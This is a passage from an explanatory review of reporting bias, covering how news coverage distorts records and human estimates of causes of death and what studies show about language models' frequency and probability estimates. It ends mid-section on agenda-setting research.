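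The CLIP results may not carry over to models that generate text, but captions don't seem to fully explain those models' spatial errors either. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) found that the benefit of more spatial training data soon levelled off, and that spatial understanding depended heavily on how the image-processing part of a model encodes position. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports that a larger language component brought only limited gains on harder spatial questions, while a large improvement coincided with a much bigger image-processing component. A survey by Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026), concludes that studies attributing these errors to a lack of spatial data do not rule out the architecture or the training objective as causes.

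To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model on the same images twice, once with ordinary captions and once with captions written under the new instructions.

### Missing and distorted information

The colour studies and the caption studies concern different kinds of reporting bias. Writers describing bananas mention green disproportionately often but still mention both colours, so the text is distorted. Writers seldom mention any position, so that information is mostly missing.

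Distortion can be corrected if a model learns what people consider worth mentioning. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built an image classifier on this principle. For each word, it estimates separately whether the thing is present and whether a person would mention it:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

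The training data records only what captions mention. But people call a yellow scooter yellow, so the classifier can learn what yellow looks like from those examples and recognise it on a banana whose caption doesn't mention the colour. Even the COCO object that captions omit most often is mentioned in about half the captions of images that show it, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from.

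Training puts little pressure on a caption-writing model to learn spatial relations when few captions depend on them. Suppose one caption in 1,000 depends on position and the model guesses equally among four positions. Its penalty is ln 4, or about 1.39, on each of those captions, but only 0.0014 per caption when averaged over all captions.

A model may also be unable to apply what it learns about one case to others. Unlike a colour, a spatial relation can look quite different from one case to the next, as with a ball under a desk and a ball under water. "Before" and "after" are even harder, because what the moment before an event looks like depends on the event.

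Kamath and colleagues tested this difference in 2023. They took CLIP's numbers for a red mug, subtracted those for a yellow mug, added those for a yellow bowl, and checked whether the result was closest to the numbers for a red bowl. This worked for 61% of colour combinations but only 9% of the equivalent combinations with prepositions. However, each picture in the colour test had only one object, and CLIP is also poor at matching colours to objects when a scene contains several.

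Image captions rarely use negation. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that people use it mainly when something they expect is absent, as in "A man without a shirt playing tennis". About a third of the negative captions in Flickr30K are about people without shirts, so a model that learned negation from these captions would have few examples to learn from, and they would be unrepresentative.

The evidence does not show whether scale corrects distortion but not omission. Very large text-only models overcame much of the bias in colours, but the largest OpenCLIP model has little more than a billion parameters, and text-only models of that size also did badly on colours. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of bias in the same series of models at the same sizes.

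## Causes of death in the news and in people's estimates

Deaths are better recorded than breaths, blinks and thoughts, where researchers had to guess roughly how often the event happens. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assigns one main cause to every death in the country, and digital archives let researchers count the news articles about each cause. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also asked people to estimate the number of deaths from each cause. Researchers can therefore compare the recorded deaths with both the news coverage and people's estimates.

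### Deaths and news articles

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares US deaths in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. It covers the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of US deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths among the 15 but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

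A methods document also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) lists the search terms. An article counted toward a cause if it contained one of that cause's keywords and had related words, such as "diabetes" and "insulin", within 1,000 words of each other. This removed most passing mentions.

Dividing a cause's share of coverage by its share of deaths gives its reporting rate relative to the average for all 15 causes. A value of 1 means that the cause gets an average number of articles per death. For the *New York Times*, the figures are:

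| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage ÷ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | roughly 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | 18,240 |

(The coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are worked out from the published ratios.)

Per death, terrorism got about 190,000 times as many articles as heart disease. But the terrorism figure counts only the 16 deaths in the United States, while the articles include terrorism in foreign conflicts, and 2023 was the year of the Hamas attack on Israel. If only one terrorism article in a hundred were about the United States, terrorism's ratio would fall from 18,240 to about 200, which is still very high.

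The homicide search was also broader than the one for heart disease, because it included words such as "assault" and "shooting" and so could count articles about crimes in which nobody died. The heart disease search, as Acisu prints it, has a typo ("hease" where "disease" probably belongs) and would miss an article that repeated "heart disease" but used no other heart-related term. Even if the typo halved the number of articles found, heart disease would still have only about a fifth of the coverage that its deaths would suggest.

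Acisu reports three checks. Also counting articles that mentioned a cause only once added many articles but did not change the overall pattern much. A search of more than 200 US news sources gave similar shares, with more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism. A comparison with deaths worldwide in 2021 still showed far too much coverage of homicide and terrorism, and almost none of malaria or tuberculosis.

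Older studies found the same imbalance. Isch's *Death in the news* describes a University of Pennsylvania analysis of 14 causes of death in major US publications from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore received about 11,600 times as many articles per death as heart disease, far below the 190,000 times for 2023. One likely reason is that the earlier period includes the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. The number of articles per death for a very rare event depends heavily on which years a researcher picks.

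The Pennsylvania team also found that newspapers write more about a cause of death when it kills more people, but changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Someone who followed the news for 20 years would learn little about which causes were becoming more common from how much coverage each one received.

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared two newspapers with death statistics. Seenthis' *Charting Death* quotes their finding that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together. According to the same quotation, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. This must be a mistake, because the ratio is about 92 based on the death rates in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which Combs co-wrote. At that ratio, homicide got roughly 280 times as many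 articles per death as disease did.

Other genres report causes of death at different rates. Obituaries often mention the cause once and then turn to the person's life. When Acisu excluded single mentions, the small shares of stroke, cancer, Alzheimer's, kidney disease and liver disease shrank further, mostly because of obituaries. A language model also trains on passing mentions, so these diseases may be slightly less underrepresented in its training text than the main figures suggest. Entertainment favors homicides and disasters, and crime dramas, disaster films and true-crime podcasts have large audiences.

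### How well people estimate causes of death

Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of a local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, then estimated how many times more likely it was.

The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Most could tell which cause was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. They were much worse at estimating how many times more common it was. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students thought it was the more common cause, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times as common. They also estimated that motor vehicle accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio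 was 1.4. The median student was off by a factor of 22.5.

The same researchers had another 111 students compare how often words appear in ordinary English writing. These students did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 between the logarithms of the judged and true ratios, against 0.69 for causes of death. People read thousands of words a day, so they experience word frequency directly, but they learn about most causes of death from reports. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that those reports may be both too few and systematically biased.

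In a further experiment, students estimated the number of US deaths per year from each of 41 causes. One group learned beforehand that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. Some of its average estimates (geometric means) were:

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ trend | Deaths reported in a local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 | 0 |
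| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 | 49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two biases in these numbers. In what they called the primary bias, people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. This group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year.

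The secondary bias is the difference between causes that remains after removing the primary bias. The researchers drew a curve through the estimates to show what people typically answer for a cause of a given frequency, then compared each estimate with the curve. For a cause as common as homicide, the curve gives about 4,000 deaths, so the estimate of 8,441 is about twice that. The estimate for diabetes is a third of the curve's value.

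These students put the number of homicides at less than half the true figure, although popular accounts often say that people overestimate homicide. They overestimated it only relative to other causes, because they underestimated most common diseases by much more. Heart disease killed 39 times as many people as homicide, but by their estimates it killed only about three times as many.

The newspaper column counts deaths reported in the Eugene *Register-Guard* on 184 days in 1975. Homicides were less common than suicides, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides. The number of reported deaths correlated at 0.59 with the secondary bias in the group shown here, and at 0.56 in a second group that had learned the number of electrocutions instead. No other single measure the researchers tried predicted this bias as well.

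For some pairs of causes, coverage and estimates differed in the same direction even though the real death rates were almost equal. Fires and drownings each killed about 7,380 people a year. The newspaper reported 94 deaths in fires and 47 drownings, and the students estimated 3,814 and 1,989, so both coverage and estimates were about twice as high for fire. But other causes did not follow this pattern. The newspaper reported one death from emphysema and 15 from accidental falls, yet students gave emphysema the higher estimate, although it was only about a quarter more common. Students also overestimated deaths from botulism almost 200-fold, although it did not appear in the newspaper on the sampled days.

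Warning people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. One group also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On average, 53.8% of this group improved on the earlier answer, compared with 52.4% of those who had not read the explanation.

### The availability heuristic and its critics

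Lichtenstein and colleagues explained much of this with the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because people remember more examples of common events, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as a film about shark attacks, makes an event memorable.

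The heuristic could produce both biases. If people recall about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates for the two will be too close together, which is the primary bias. If murders are easier to recall than equally common deaths from a disease, murders will seem more frequent, which is the secondary bias.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, object that researchers had used the heuristic to explain results afterwards without testing its predictions. It was also ambiguous, since it could mean counting the examples one remembers or sensing how easily they would come to mind. The researchers therefore defined four ways in which people might judge a risk, and compared each with people's actual answers:

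- They recall deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances.
- They go by how familiar the word for the risk is. The researchers measured this by how often the word appeared in print.
- They keep a roughly accurate count of events, but errors in memory pull their estimates towards the average.
- They use what they know about the whole category, such as diseases or natural disasters.

People's estimates best fitted two hypotheses, that they judge by the deaths they recall or by roughly accurate counts, and it was almost impossible to tell which fitted better. The hypothesis closest to reporting bias, that people judge by how often they have seen or heard the word for a cause of death, fitted less well.

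The explanation from errors in memory is known as regression toward the mean. A person with unreliable information about a risk does well to move the estimate towards the average risk, and the less reliable the information, the larger this move should be. On a logarithmic scale, a simple version is

log(estimate) = m + r × (log(true number) − m)

where m is the average of the logarithms and r, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the information. Suppose the average corresponds to 1,000 deaths and r is 0.5. Then a cause that kills 10 people gets an estimate of 100, and one that kills 100,000 gets an estimate of 10,000. The person overestimates the rare cause and underestimates the common one without having seen any biased news. This can explain the primary bias, but not why students gave twice as high an estimate for fires as for equally common drownings.

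### News coverage or personal acquaintances

The correlation between coverage and errors doesn't show that one causes the other. A fire that kills a family is more dramatic than a single drowning, so editors may be more likely to report it and people more likely to remember it, even if they heard about it from a neighbour. Students also know more people who have died in car accidents than from strokes, because most of their friends are young. Hertwig and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Benjamin and Dougan (1997), which found that the answers in the 1978 study reflected deaths in the participants' own age group.

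Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the link between news and estimates on the original 1978 data and on two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland. He compared each cause of death's rank in the statistics with its rank in the media and in people's estimates. All three data sets showed that the media overreported dramatic causes, but only the 1978 data showed that people overestimated them. When the three data sets were combined, the evidence was about 7 to 1 against overestimation.

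The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall in their own social circle did predict their answers. The evidence favored this link by about 120 to 1, and favored the absence of a link with media coverage by about 6 to 1. *How do people judge risks* (2012), the study behind the Swiss data, had also found that risks people encountered in the media played a negligible role. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the news because they know that news is unrepresentative.

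This is good evidence against the usual account, but the overall result became inconclusive when Pachur added eight data sets that had estimates but no measure of coverage. Ranks also don't show how far off people's estimates are. A person who thinks heart disease kills three times as many people as homicide ranks them correctly, although the true ratio in 1978 was 39 to 1.

His result for the 1978 data has a different weakness. He classified causes as dramatic partly from remarks that Lichtenstein and colleagues made after seeing which causes people had overestimated, so some agreement between his classification and the overestimates was almost guaranteed. However, a separate group of 250 people rated how dramatic the causes were, and their ratings led to the same conclusions.

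Experiments can test causation more directly. *The narrative bias revisited* found that stories about single cases changed how probable people thought an event was. Increasing the number of stories about the event made no difference as long as their share of all the stories stayed the same. Stories can therefore cause errors, at least in the laboratory, where participants may have little other information. In everyday life, most people can also draw on what has happened to their relatives and friends.

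### What this implies for a system that learns only from text

A language model has no relatives or friends to learn from, so even if news coverage has little effect on people's estimates, that is no reason to expect the same of a model. It gets some of the same information from obituaries, memoirs and posts about family members, but these have their own reporting biases.

Few people remember mortality statistics, but a model may have seen the official figures many times in training. The students' estimate for heart disease was 28 times too low, whereas a model that learned the right number can repeat it, even if it has read about many murders. The size of human errors therefore doesn't predict the size of a model's errors, particularly for national death totals that official tables list.

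The primary bias is more likely to carry over to language models, because regression toward the mean can affect any system that estimates from unreliable information. A model might overestimate deaths from botulism and underestimate deaths from strokes even if its training text covered both in proportion to the deaths they cause. This pattern in a model's estimates would therefore be weak evidence of reporting bias. A better test would use causes that kill the same number of people but get different amounts of coverage, such as fires and drownings in 1975.

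## The numbers language models give when asked how common something is

A model that has learned an official figure, such as the yearly number of murders, can repeat it even if murders are too common in the stories it writes. A model that hasn't learned the exact figure requested may give one for a similar event, place or year, or estimate one from looser associations. Reporting bias can affect either kind of answer, because events with a lot of coverage supply more figures to borrow and more associations. Post-training also influences whether a model gives a number at all and how high its numbers tend to be.

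Comparing a model's training text, its stated answers and the world would show where a wrong estimate comes from. None of the following studies makes the full comparison.

### Diseases and demographic groups

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text made for training language models. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile. The counts therefore come from the models' own training text, which Shwartz and Choi did not have when they compared murders and breaths.

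The researchers scored sentences built on ten patterns instead of asking the models for numbers. One pattern states that patients with a certain disease "are usually" members of a certain group in America. For each disease, they ranked the groups by average score. They based the real-world ranking on prevalence, the share of a group's members who have the disease. Suitable CDC figures existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

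They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on seven pairs and disagree on three have a τ of 0.4. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0.

For Pythia and Mamba models of every size, Kendall's τ between the model's ranking and real prevalence was near zero. The models' rankings were usually closer to the text than to real prevalence, especially on gender, but they were not close to either. In The Pile, white people are the group most often mentioned near 87 of the 89 diseases, and Indigenous people are second to last for 86. By contrast, the models often ranked white or Black people first, and they ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease. On gender, the larger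 models followed the text less closely than the smaller ones. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the models' scores align with the text regardless of size, but their results offer little support for this.

A more basic problem with the comparison with the world is that prevalence is a rate within a group, while the sentence about who the patients "usually" are is about what share of patients each group makes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a population of 100,000, group A has 60,000 members, of whom 8% have a disease, and group B has 1,000 members, of whom 12% have it. Prevalence is higher in group B, but group A has 4,800 patients and group B has only 120.

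| Group | Members | Prevalence | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 8% | 4,800 |
| B | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

The disease is more prevalent in group B, but most patients are from group A because group A is larger. A newspaper that wrote one article about each patient would mention group A forty times as often as group B, even with no reporting bias. A model that gave group A the highest score would also be right about the sentence. Indigenous people are a small group but often rank first by real prevalence in the CDC data, so this problem could account for much of the mismatch on race.

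It matters much less for gender, because there are about as many men as women. The CDC data cover only these two groups, so τ is either 1 or −1 for each disease. An average near zero means that the models put men and women in the right order about half the time, as they would by guessing. This is better evidence that the scores do not reflect the world, although it rests on only 15 diseases.

The text counts are also imprecise. For example, "white" in "white blood cells" counts as a mention of white people, because software that could tell the two uses apart was too slow for a collection of this size.

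Chen and colleagues also tested models with other training text, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, in four languages. The τ between the models' rankings and real prevalence ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. Neither post-training nor extra training on medical text brought the rankings closer to real prevalence. But in English, every kind of further training the researchers examined in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 made the model favour women more and Black people less.

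*Cross-Care* shows that sentence scores are a poor guide to who has a disease, but it doesn't show what the same models would answer if asked for the prevalence of diabetes among women. The researchers mention such questions as a different way to test a model's knowledge. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) comes a little closer by comparing associations between diseases and demographic groups in common training text with GPT-4's outputs and with US prevalence. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so this text is only a proxy for what GPT-4 learned from.

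### Death tolls of airstrikes

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people specific airstrikes had killed. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from a database of violent events kept by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Each question gave the attacker, the date and the place. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the targeted group.

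| Attacker's language / targeted group's language | Estimate in the attacker's language | Evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew / Arabic | 34% lower (± 11) | 50 / 7 |
| Turkish / Kurdish | 33% lower (± 12) | 52 / 0 |

An answer is evasive if the model denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. The article gives these figures as plain numbers, but they are probably percentages. Counting evasive answers as zero deaths raises the average gap to more than 50%, which 50 evasive answers out of the 2,500 in each language could not do.

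To check whether newspapers in each language print different death tolls, Steinert and Kazenwadel searched a news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. The tolls in these reports matched those in the UCDP database. GPT-3.5 gave lower figures in Hebrew than in Arabic, but its figures in both languages were significantly higher than those in the Arabic reports. The database and the Arabic press could still both have missed some deaths, because the UCDP takes its figures largely from international news.

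The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular strike with its toll, and instead gave tolls from strikes with more coverage or running totals for a whole conflict. Strikes that kill many people get more coverage, so borrowed figures would tend to be too high. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine strikes kill two people each and get one article each, while a tenth kills 40 people and gets 50 articles. The average toll per strike is

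(9 × 2 + 40) ÷ 10 = 5.8

but the average toll per article is

(9 × 2 + 50 × 40) ÷ 59 ≈ 34

Every article in this example is accurate, but deadlier strikes are more likely to be reported. A model that answered with a typical death toll from the articles would therefore overstate the toll of most strikes by a factor of 17.

This could also explain the difference between languages. If the deadliest strikes get more coverage in the language of the people they hit, the text a model learns from would contain higher death tolls in that language, and may contain very few tolls in the attacker's language. Of the 50 Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one with a Turkish report that gave any death toll, which fits the large number of evasive answers in Turkish.

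The best direct evidence of borrowing death tolls from other attacks is a frequent answer in Turkish that mentions 13 Turkish dead in a cave. The Kurdish militant group PKK killed these captives in February 2021. The killings were widely reported but had nothing to do with the Turkish airstrikes in the questions. Steinert and Kazenwadel did not systematically match the wrong tolls to other attacks, so borrowing is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

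The prompt may have contributed to the errors. The researchers told the model that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because neutral instructions led to too many answers without an exact number. Without the expert prompt, the model might have given vague answers in place of some of the wrong figures.

When they asked more openly what had happened in a strike, the wording of the answers also differed by language. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

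GPT-3.5 is now very old. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found differences in the same direction, but GPT-4 is old too. A current model that can search the news might look up the toll of a strike instead of relying on its training data.

### Press freedom

One explanation for language models' errors about press freedom is a version of reporting bias, although press freedom is not a frequency. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six models each answer all 117 questions in the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index for 180 countries. Reporters Without Borders, which publishes the index, has experts answer the questionnaire and scores each country up to 100, where higher means freer. The researchers turned the models' answers into scores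 in nearly the same way.

All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did, and the gap was larger for freer countries. The last two columns below show the expected error for countries with index scores of 30 and 90, based on the straight line the researchers fitted to each model's errors.

| Model | Countries rated too low | Average error | Error at 30 | Error at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
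| GPT-4 | 97% | −17 | −12 | −23 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96% | −17 | −8 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93% | −16 | −6 | −28 |
| Falcon | 89% | −17 | +1 | −40 |
| Mistral Large | 87% | −12 | −3 | −23 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −6 | −1 | −11 |

Loaiza and colleagues believe one cause is that people can publish more freely in some countries than in others. Journalists in a free country can report threats to colleagues and bad media laws, so the training text contains many complaints about how the press is treated there. Authoritarian governments suppress such reports. A model that judged by the number of complaints would underrate press freedom in free countries, just as someone who judged by the number of articles about plane crashes would overestimate the danger of flying.

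They did not test this explanation. They could have counted reports of abuses against journalists in each country and checked whether, among countries with similar index scores, the models made larger errors for those with more reports.

Their paper does not consider regression toward the mean, which would also make a model rate free countries too low. Across all six models, the fitted errors fall by about 0.25 points for every extra point on the index, as they would if a model moved each country's rating a quarter of the way toward the average.

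Regression alone would give an average error of zero, but the models' average errors run from −6 to −17, so something else must lower the scores. Negative coverage could do this, and so could a difference in how models and experts understand the answer options. The experts' scores are also judgments, not direct measurements of press freedom.

Five of the six models rated their developer's home country higher than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek's score for China was almost 20 points above the index. Loaiza and colleagues suggest three possible causes: biases in the training data, post-training on human ratings, and language models' tendency to favour an in-group. They suggest the last two only for this home bias, not for the larger errors in free countries. The amount of negative reporting alone can't easily explain home bias, since Gemini and Falcon rated China lower than expected.

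The models rated each country question by question and were not asked for its published score. The index is well known, so a model could give a country's published score correctly and still give questionnaire answers that place the country 20 points lower.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested more recent models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each of 16 models for the probability that things would go well. In a separate question, they asked for the probability that things would go badly. One of the two outcomes has to happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. The researchers defined a measure called skew:

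skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A model counts as optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

These labels are misleading. The formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so success and failure count equally, and exchanging them changes nothing. Take a scenario in which the true chance of success is 50%:

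| Answers | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hopeful, but consistent | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Too gloomy, but consistent | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Too high for both outcomes | 57 | 56 | +13 |

The bottom row has the rounded averages for GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models that Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. They acknowledge that its skew comes from inflating both probabilities. But the problem applies to the measure in general. The measure shows whether a model gives too much probability to the outcomes a question names, and can't detect a consistent preference for good outcomes.

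This may be the more useful finding for questions about frequency. If most models overstate the chance of whatever the user asks about, they would overestimate murders even if the training text covered murders in proportion to how often they happen. To blame reporting bias, researchers would have to ask about dull events in the same way and show that the models overestimate murders by more.

The scenarios are invented, so there is no true probability to compare the answers with. Using invented scenarios also helps explain why language hardly mattered. The skews varied 4.7 times as much between models as they did for one model across six languages. If the researchers' explanation is right, the airstrike results differed by language because the text about those strikes differed, whereas no such text exists for an invented student and an invented exam.

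The researchers also gave the models 15 scenarios that stated the relevant figure, for example an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the figure it was given, and the average skew was 0.00. The error appeared only when a model had to work out a probability itself. This shows that models can use a statistic stated in the question, which is much easier than recalling one from training. If the Arabic reports were in its training text, GPT-3.5 was trained on the correct tolls of the airstrikes and still gave the wrong ones.

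Adding one encouraging sentence to the question raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of this change is reasonable, because a founder with ten years of experience in an industry probably has a better chance than a beginner.

### How post-training shifts the estimates

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training. Both versions of each model had learned from the same pretraining text, so that text can't explain the change.

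| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The researchers suggest this is because Alibaba rewarded Qwen more for truthful answers and Meta rewarded Llama more for helpful ones, but they did not test that explanation.

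They also conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, but their evidence does not establish this. Post-training lowered the skew of the smaller Qwen models, yet the two large Qwen models in the main test have skews of +9.6 and +11.2 after post-training. Models in one family also share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs are not independent tests. Some of the figures from before post-training are based on incomplete data, because two of the Llama models gave answers in a usable form only about 60% of the time at that stage.

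Still, post-training moved the sum of two probabilities by up to 54 points without any change to the pretraining text. A wrong estimate from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining text, unless the model made the same error before post-training. None of the studies of airstrikes and press freedom checked this, and they could not have done so for models like GPT-4, whose untuned versions are not public.

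The wording of the question also affects the numbers. In a small test with seven models, researchers asked how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario were, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The sum of the two ratings exceeded 100 by 16 to 42 points. When they asked how strongly the models recommended acting and not acting, the sums for six of the seven models were 13 to 69 points below 100. There is no reason for the opportunity and risk ratings to add up to 100, because both can be very significant. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the first result as a focus on opportunities and the second as caution.

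### Whether a warning helps

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that explaining the effects of publicity to students hardly improved their estimates of how common different causes of death are. Cho and Koshiyama similarly told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew of +10.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings against a wider range of errors in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. It measured each error by giving a model the same task with and without something that might mislead it, such as an irrelevant number. It also compared prompts that encouraged the error with prompts that discouraged it. The discouraging prompts worked well against the tendency to choose whichever option comes first. For errors in judging probabilities and making decisions,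 however, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the discouraging prompts than with the encouraging ones.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether models use something like the availability heuristic, though its name suggests it might, because none of its tasks involves estimating how often a vivid event happens. One pair of its prompts describes the heuristic. Both versions say that vivid, recent or emotionally striking events are easier to recall. One adds that such events often feel more frequent than they are, and the other that ease of recall is not a reliable sign of frequency. In the tasks that go with these prompts, a model chooses the better of two texts, and it counts as biased if its choice depends on which text comes first. This happened in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

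Huang and colleagues also looked for directions in the models' internal numbers that separate encouraging prompts from discouraging ones. They could tell the two apart with 97.8% accuracy. Shifting the internal numbers along these directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, although one kind of shift made Qwen much worse at other tasks. This suggests a way to correct some errors without changing the prompt. The prompts differ in wording, and the directions may partly reflect that, so the results don't show that the researchers located an availability heuristic inside the models.

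### Estimates for causes of death

None of these studies compares a model's estimates for causes of death, crimes or road accidents with official statistics. They do suggest which errors to expect, depending on where the model can get the figure.

The distortion can disappear completely when the question contains the statistic, as it did in the 15 scenarios with a stated rate. Models are also likely to give accurate national totals, such as US deaths from heart disease, though this is only a prediction. Errors are more likely when the correct figure belongs to one obscure event among many similar ones, as with the airstrikes, or when no text states the figure and the model has to form a judgment, as with the press freedom questionnaire. The models made errors in both cases even though the researchers asked them directly.

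A good test would include questions whose answers aren't in published tables. Researchers could choose pairs of equally common causes of death, such as fires and drownings in the 1970s, and ask for the national total and then for a less familiar figure, such as the number of deaths in one county in one month. If coverage distorts a model's estimates, the model should give a higher figure for the better-covered cause, and the gap should be wider for the county than for the country. Researchers could then repeat the questions with the official rate in the prompt, and on the model from before post-training, to see how much of the gap comes from the pretraining text.

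## News coverage and judgments of importance

People can check an estimate of a flood's death toll against the official record, but they can't check a judgment of the flood's importance this way. Two people who agree on the number of deaths can still disagree about how much attention the flood deserves.

Communication researchers have studied agenda-setting since the late 1960s. This is the effect in which the public thinks an issue is more important the more the news covers it, whatever side people take on it. In several much newer studies, language models choose which victims or stories matter more, but almost no research examines whether news coverage explains their choices.

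### The issues that voters named

For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and counted the political stories in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news.

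The emphasis voters gave each issue had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis it received in major stories and 0.979 with the emphasis it received in minor ones. However, the paper's tables list only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a high correlation is much easier to get with so few. For individual outlets, the correlation for major stories ranged from 0.30 for *Time* to 0.96.

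Voters and editors may have reacted to the same events. The country was at war in Vietnam, so even someone who had read only one article about the war had good reason to name foreign policy as an important issue. McCombs and Shaw reply that few voters could follow national politics except through the news. This shows that voters depended on the news for information, but not that the number of stories influenced them more than their content. Editors might also have followed their readers' interests. McCombs and Shaw think this unlikely, because other studies had found that journalists and readers disagree about what is newsworthy, and because five of the nine outlets were national. They acknowledge that their correlations don't prove agenda-setting.

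Following the same issues over time gives somewhat better evidence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news about AI, describes earlier Swedish research in which issues with more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public. The research found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda.

### Experiments with edited newscasts

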